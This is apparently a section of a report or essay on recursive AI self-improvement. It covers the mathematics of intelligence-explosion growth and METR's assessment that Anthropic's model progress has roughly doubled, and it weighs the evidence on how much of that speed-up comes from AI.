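| Doublings completed | Speed | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
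| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.625 | 48.5 |

The minimum makes no difference for the first 46.5 months. After that, every doubling takes a month, so growth is exponential and speed no longer becomes infinite at month 48. But the machines still become 4,096 times as fast every year, compared with about 1.4 times at the start.

Growth becomes exponential here because every turn doubles the speed. If the gain per turn also increased, growth could remain super-exponential even with the same one-month minimum, as in the stepwise example with r = 2. Ord therefore warns against using the doubling time, which mixes the length of a turn with the size of its gain. The doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

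Real generation times vary widely. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the code that connects a language model to its tools, in seconds. Ord thinks the fastest of these loops would soon run out of gains because it changes such a small part of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, which rewrote only the code around a fixed model, fits this description fairly well. An explosion could last only if the short loops kept receiving improvements from the long ones.

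### Ceilings and phases

Generation times limit how fast ability can grow. Other limits apply to the level it can reach, and Ord lists six, from the most remote to the nearest:

1. Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even an optimal reasoner can't predict every chaotic system.
2. Resources are finite. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but we have access to only one of them, and expansion to others would be slow.
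3. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a computer than some other kind of algorithm would.
5. Training data may lack information about many skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
6. The AI that starts the process may have defects that stop it earlier.

An explosion might end at any of these six limits, and two explosions that started from different AI systems might end at different levels. People who discuss the aftermath often assume that an explosion would end only at the first limit, and so imagine a perfectly rational or nearly omniscient machine, but the mathematics of growth does not support that assumption.

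Singular growth can also run into a ceiling. Suppose dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1000), where A is ability, starting at 1, and t is time in years. Growth is almost hyperbolic at first and levels off at 1,000. Ability takes nearly eleven months to reach 10, then rises from 10 to 990 in about 40 days.

Ord combines both kinds of limit in a scenario he finds quite plausible. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth at today's pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall from human speeds towards machine speeds, and growth is super-exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate. Growth finally slows and levels off at whichever ceiling comes first. In Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum, the super-exponential phase lasts 46.5 months.

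On this account, advocates and sceptics could each be right about a different part of the same curve. A hyperbola fitted to the second phase would match that phase well but give wrong predictions for everything after it.

### What a local measurement can settle

Ord shows that researchers can't predict the outcome from the returns they measure now without a strong assumption about the shape of the whole curve. Whether growth is singular depends on returns at every level up to infinity, and strong returns later can make up for weak ones over one stretch. A growth exponent above 1 over the observed range is evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

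Thorstad makes the same objection to Chalmers and Turing. It applies equally to the evidence for his own side, since falling productivity in drug research, or even in past AI research, shows only part of the curve. Most estimates of returns to software research describe a period when people did nearly all the work.

Measurement error makes prediction even harder near the threshold. In the table of growth exponents, the curves for 0.9 and 1.1 are only about 10 per cent apart at t = 1. Tadepalli's interval for the returns to efficiency runs from less than half the threshold to more than twice it. Ord suggests also tracking how the returns change over time, and requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

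A loop can cause trouble without crossing the threshold. The growth exponent determines the shape of the curve, and the constant k determines how fast progress moves along it. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the exponent, a loop with r = 0.9 would reach 1,024 after one year instead of ten, while the loop with r = 1.1 and no speed-up would take five. Ord worries about this constant tenfold speed-up. Safety research and government might not speed up with it, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals would have the equivalent of several years' lead.

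## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration now comes from AI. If so, AI is already a substantial cause of its own progress, but the pace might still level off.

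METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they worked about as many hours as two and a half full-time people and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI agents.

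Few people had expected such a high figure. METR reasons that research gets harder as it advances and that progress depends on computing power, so a large acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

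### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and gave the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Like Elo ratings, the scale has no natural zero, so the speed-up refers to points gained per year, not percentage growth.

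The estimate relies partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Before METR had those results, Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

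Other choices change the result more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The first explanation would matter because a slow baseline makes later progress look like a larger acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45.

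The shape of the curve is uncertain too. METR argues against a single jump with no change in the trend. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits quite well. There are too few new models to rule out either account.

METR, drawing also on the unpublished evidence, judges that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or to 3. The estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, or too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months. METR also found that the index has sometimes risen less than the models' real-world effects.

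### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If progress now runs at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

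Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as working without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what employees had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. If everyone writes code 12 times as quickly but experiments take as long as before, a team may finish only a few more projects.

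METR had raised similar doubts in the spring. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

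Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

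In its August risk report, the company had already acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2 and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it gave readers little sense of how close to 2 the estimate was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

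The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is met if the company judges that progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and that the automation of research is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock market flotation, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

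### Measures from the developers

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before (Kwa, 2026). In one simple model, research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives twice the research if nothing else changes. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the gain is smaller if Claude writes longer programs than people would for the same job.

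In September, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth has to slow eventually. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude led half the projects and each took as long as before, the index would nearly double, but research would be no faster.

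A test of a single skill shows even faster gains. Anthropic asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small language model, a task that is part of AI research. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, just over four doublings in eleven months. But any task has a fastest possible program, which limits the speed-up. Progress beyond that limit would require different tasks, which may not improve at the same rate.

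OpenAI uses thresholds instead of an index. In November 2026 it rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can therefore reach High while people still direct all the research. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise either by an AI research scientist of superhuman ability or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

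### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. She also argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that AI must have sped up the researchers far more than it has sped up progress.

She starts from the two sources of better models, larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If training runs keep growing at the old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. (Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.) Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power grows as before, then for algorithms to improve three times as fast, labour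 must be nine times as large (three squared).

The table applies the same assumptions to other amounts of labour.

| Research labour multiplied by | Speed of progress in algorithms | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

On these assumptions, the employees' 12-fold figure and METR's twofold figure are compatible, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both equal splits are assumed and the polls are poor evidence. Under the same assumptions, Kwa's lower bound, a doubling of researchers' output, would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth.

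The table applies only to the start of the acceleration. Researchers who progress faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so each improvement takes more work. Hiring at the old rate would no longer be enough, and AI would have to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed. Cotra therefore suggests, with wide uncertainty, that labour may now need to be about ten times as productive.

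METR's result is relevant to the dispute over whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If AI assistance has caused most of a doubling, that estimate looks too pessimistic, at least for the past year. But METR excludes only an acceleration in training computation, so Anthropic might also have run many more experiments, or AI might have helped people learn as much from smaller ones.

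### Which objections METR's report answers

Some sceptics attribute the recent gains to AI companies' growing spending on chips. METR's finding rules out the simplest version of this objection. Larger training runs presumably still contribute much of the progress, but they were already growing before October 2025, and METR is confident that this growth did not speed up enough to explain the change.

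Spending can also speed up research by paying for more AI agents. A company that runs ten times as many agents as last year gets more research done even if the agents are no better. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi also quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. METR had access to Anthropic's spending on agents, but the findings it could publish don't separate the effect of having more agents from that of having better ones. Only the improvement in agents is recursive self-improvement in the full sense. Gains from adding agents stop when the budget runs out, unless better AI earns the money for more.

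Ramez Naam raised a different objection in a September 2026 essay, published before METR's report, in which he asked where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's figures as showing almost no improvement on the company's real research tasks. METR found an acceleration inside Anthropic, another leading company, which partly answers his objection but doesn't show what happened at OpenAI. METR also limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, whereas Naam was writing about the untidy work that researchers actually do.

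Naam has since repeated the objection with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looks at how long a task OpenAI's models can complete with 80 per cent success in the company's own work. He finds that from June to October this length grew far more slowly than predicted by METR's published trend or by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff. He attributes the gap to researchers building tests from tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released the same detail.

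Both findings could be correct, even within one company. Naam's figures cover tasks that AI completes by itself, while Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. A model that often fails on a two-day project may still save a researcher a day and a half if the researcher notices the mistakes. As long as people stay involved in the work, AI's usefulness to them can rise quickly even if what it can do alone rises slowly.

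METR's later tests support Naam's view of untidy tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

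People still have to design evaluations, which is part of AI research. This limits full automation more than it limits the current speed-up. By Tadepalli's figures, automating half of all research tasks could multiply research output up to sixfold. If that counts as six times the labour in Cotra's model, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast, even with people still doing the other half of the tasks.

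Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself remains an open question. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated its strength at about three-fifths of what that would require. Even at that strength, an outside improvement of 1 per cent would lead to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. In the long run, software would progress 2.5 times as fast as without the loop. If software previously accounted for half of all progress, and training computation kept growing as before, overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast.

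That is well within METR's interval. A doubling of the pace is therefore about what one would expect from a loop too weak to sustain itself. Such a loop would settle at a new steady speed as long as people kept adding researchers and chips. The closer the loop gets to sustaining itself, the more each increase in its strength speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.8, software progress would be five times as fast as without the loop, and at 0.9 ten times. Cunningham and colleagues thought the loop was getting stronger, but METR's report gives no estimate of its strength that would confirm or refute this.

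METR looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would slow progress over the next twelve months. It infers a significant risk of further acceleration. However, it changed its mind about the obstacles several times as more data arrived, and it is not confident in its assessment. Anthropic removed much of that analysis from the public version.

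### Telling a speed-up from compounding

If the improvement compounded, the doubled rate of progress would keep rising, because each better AI would speed up work on the next. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and thezvi draws a similar conclusion about fully automated research. But the extrapolation assumes that AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and one year of doubled progress can't establish that.

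One year's total gain is compatible with very different futures. If the index used to gain 15 points a year and then gained 29 in the year from October 2025, the increase could reflect a sudden jump followed by the old trend, a new steady pace, or a pace that rose evenly throughout the year.

| What happened | Gain in first six months | Gain in first year | Gain in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
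| A jump of 14 points at the start, then the old pace | 21.5 | 29 | 15 |
| A steady new pace | 14.5 | 29 | 29 |
| A pace that keeps rising evenly | 11 | 29 | 57 |

Anthropic's twofold threshold does not distinguish these cases, since all three produce the same yearly gain. After six months, a steady pace and a rising one differ by only 3.5 points, about twice the gap between two models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same one. Results from a few models tested at irregular dates could easily fail to show this difference. By the end of the second year it would be 28 points, which would be hard to overlook.

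METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen further is weak evidence of the third pattern while the figures remain secret. The employees' reports also suggest this pattern, but less clearly than they seem to. If AI's contribution to their work did double in a few months, progress should have accelerated further, unless the research became harder or something else held it back. By Cotra's argument, part of the growth in AI's contribution would be needed just to maintain the doubled pace.

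To tell the cases apart, a company would have to publish results from the same tests every quarter for at least two years. The tests should be hard enough that the best models don't reach the maximum score, and should include work that only an expert can judge. The results should cover unreleased models and state when each model finished training, because release dates depend on business decisions. The company would also have to report its headcount and how much computing power it used for training, for experiments and for running AI agents, because faster progress might otherwise only reflect higher spending. The time between successive models would show whether each cycle of improvement was getting shorter.

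These records would still not isolate the effect of better AI. To do that, a company could randomly assign research projects to teams using its newest model or teams using an older one, with equal staff and computing budgets. It would repeat the trial with each new generation, always using the same older model for comparison. If the two groups progressed equally fast, something other than better AI would be causing the acceleration. If the teams with the newest model had a larger lead in every generation, and the company's overall pace rose while its other inputs grew as before, that would be strong evidence of compounding. If the lead grew but the overall pace stayed at 29 points a year, AI would be getting better at research only about as fast as the research was getting harder.
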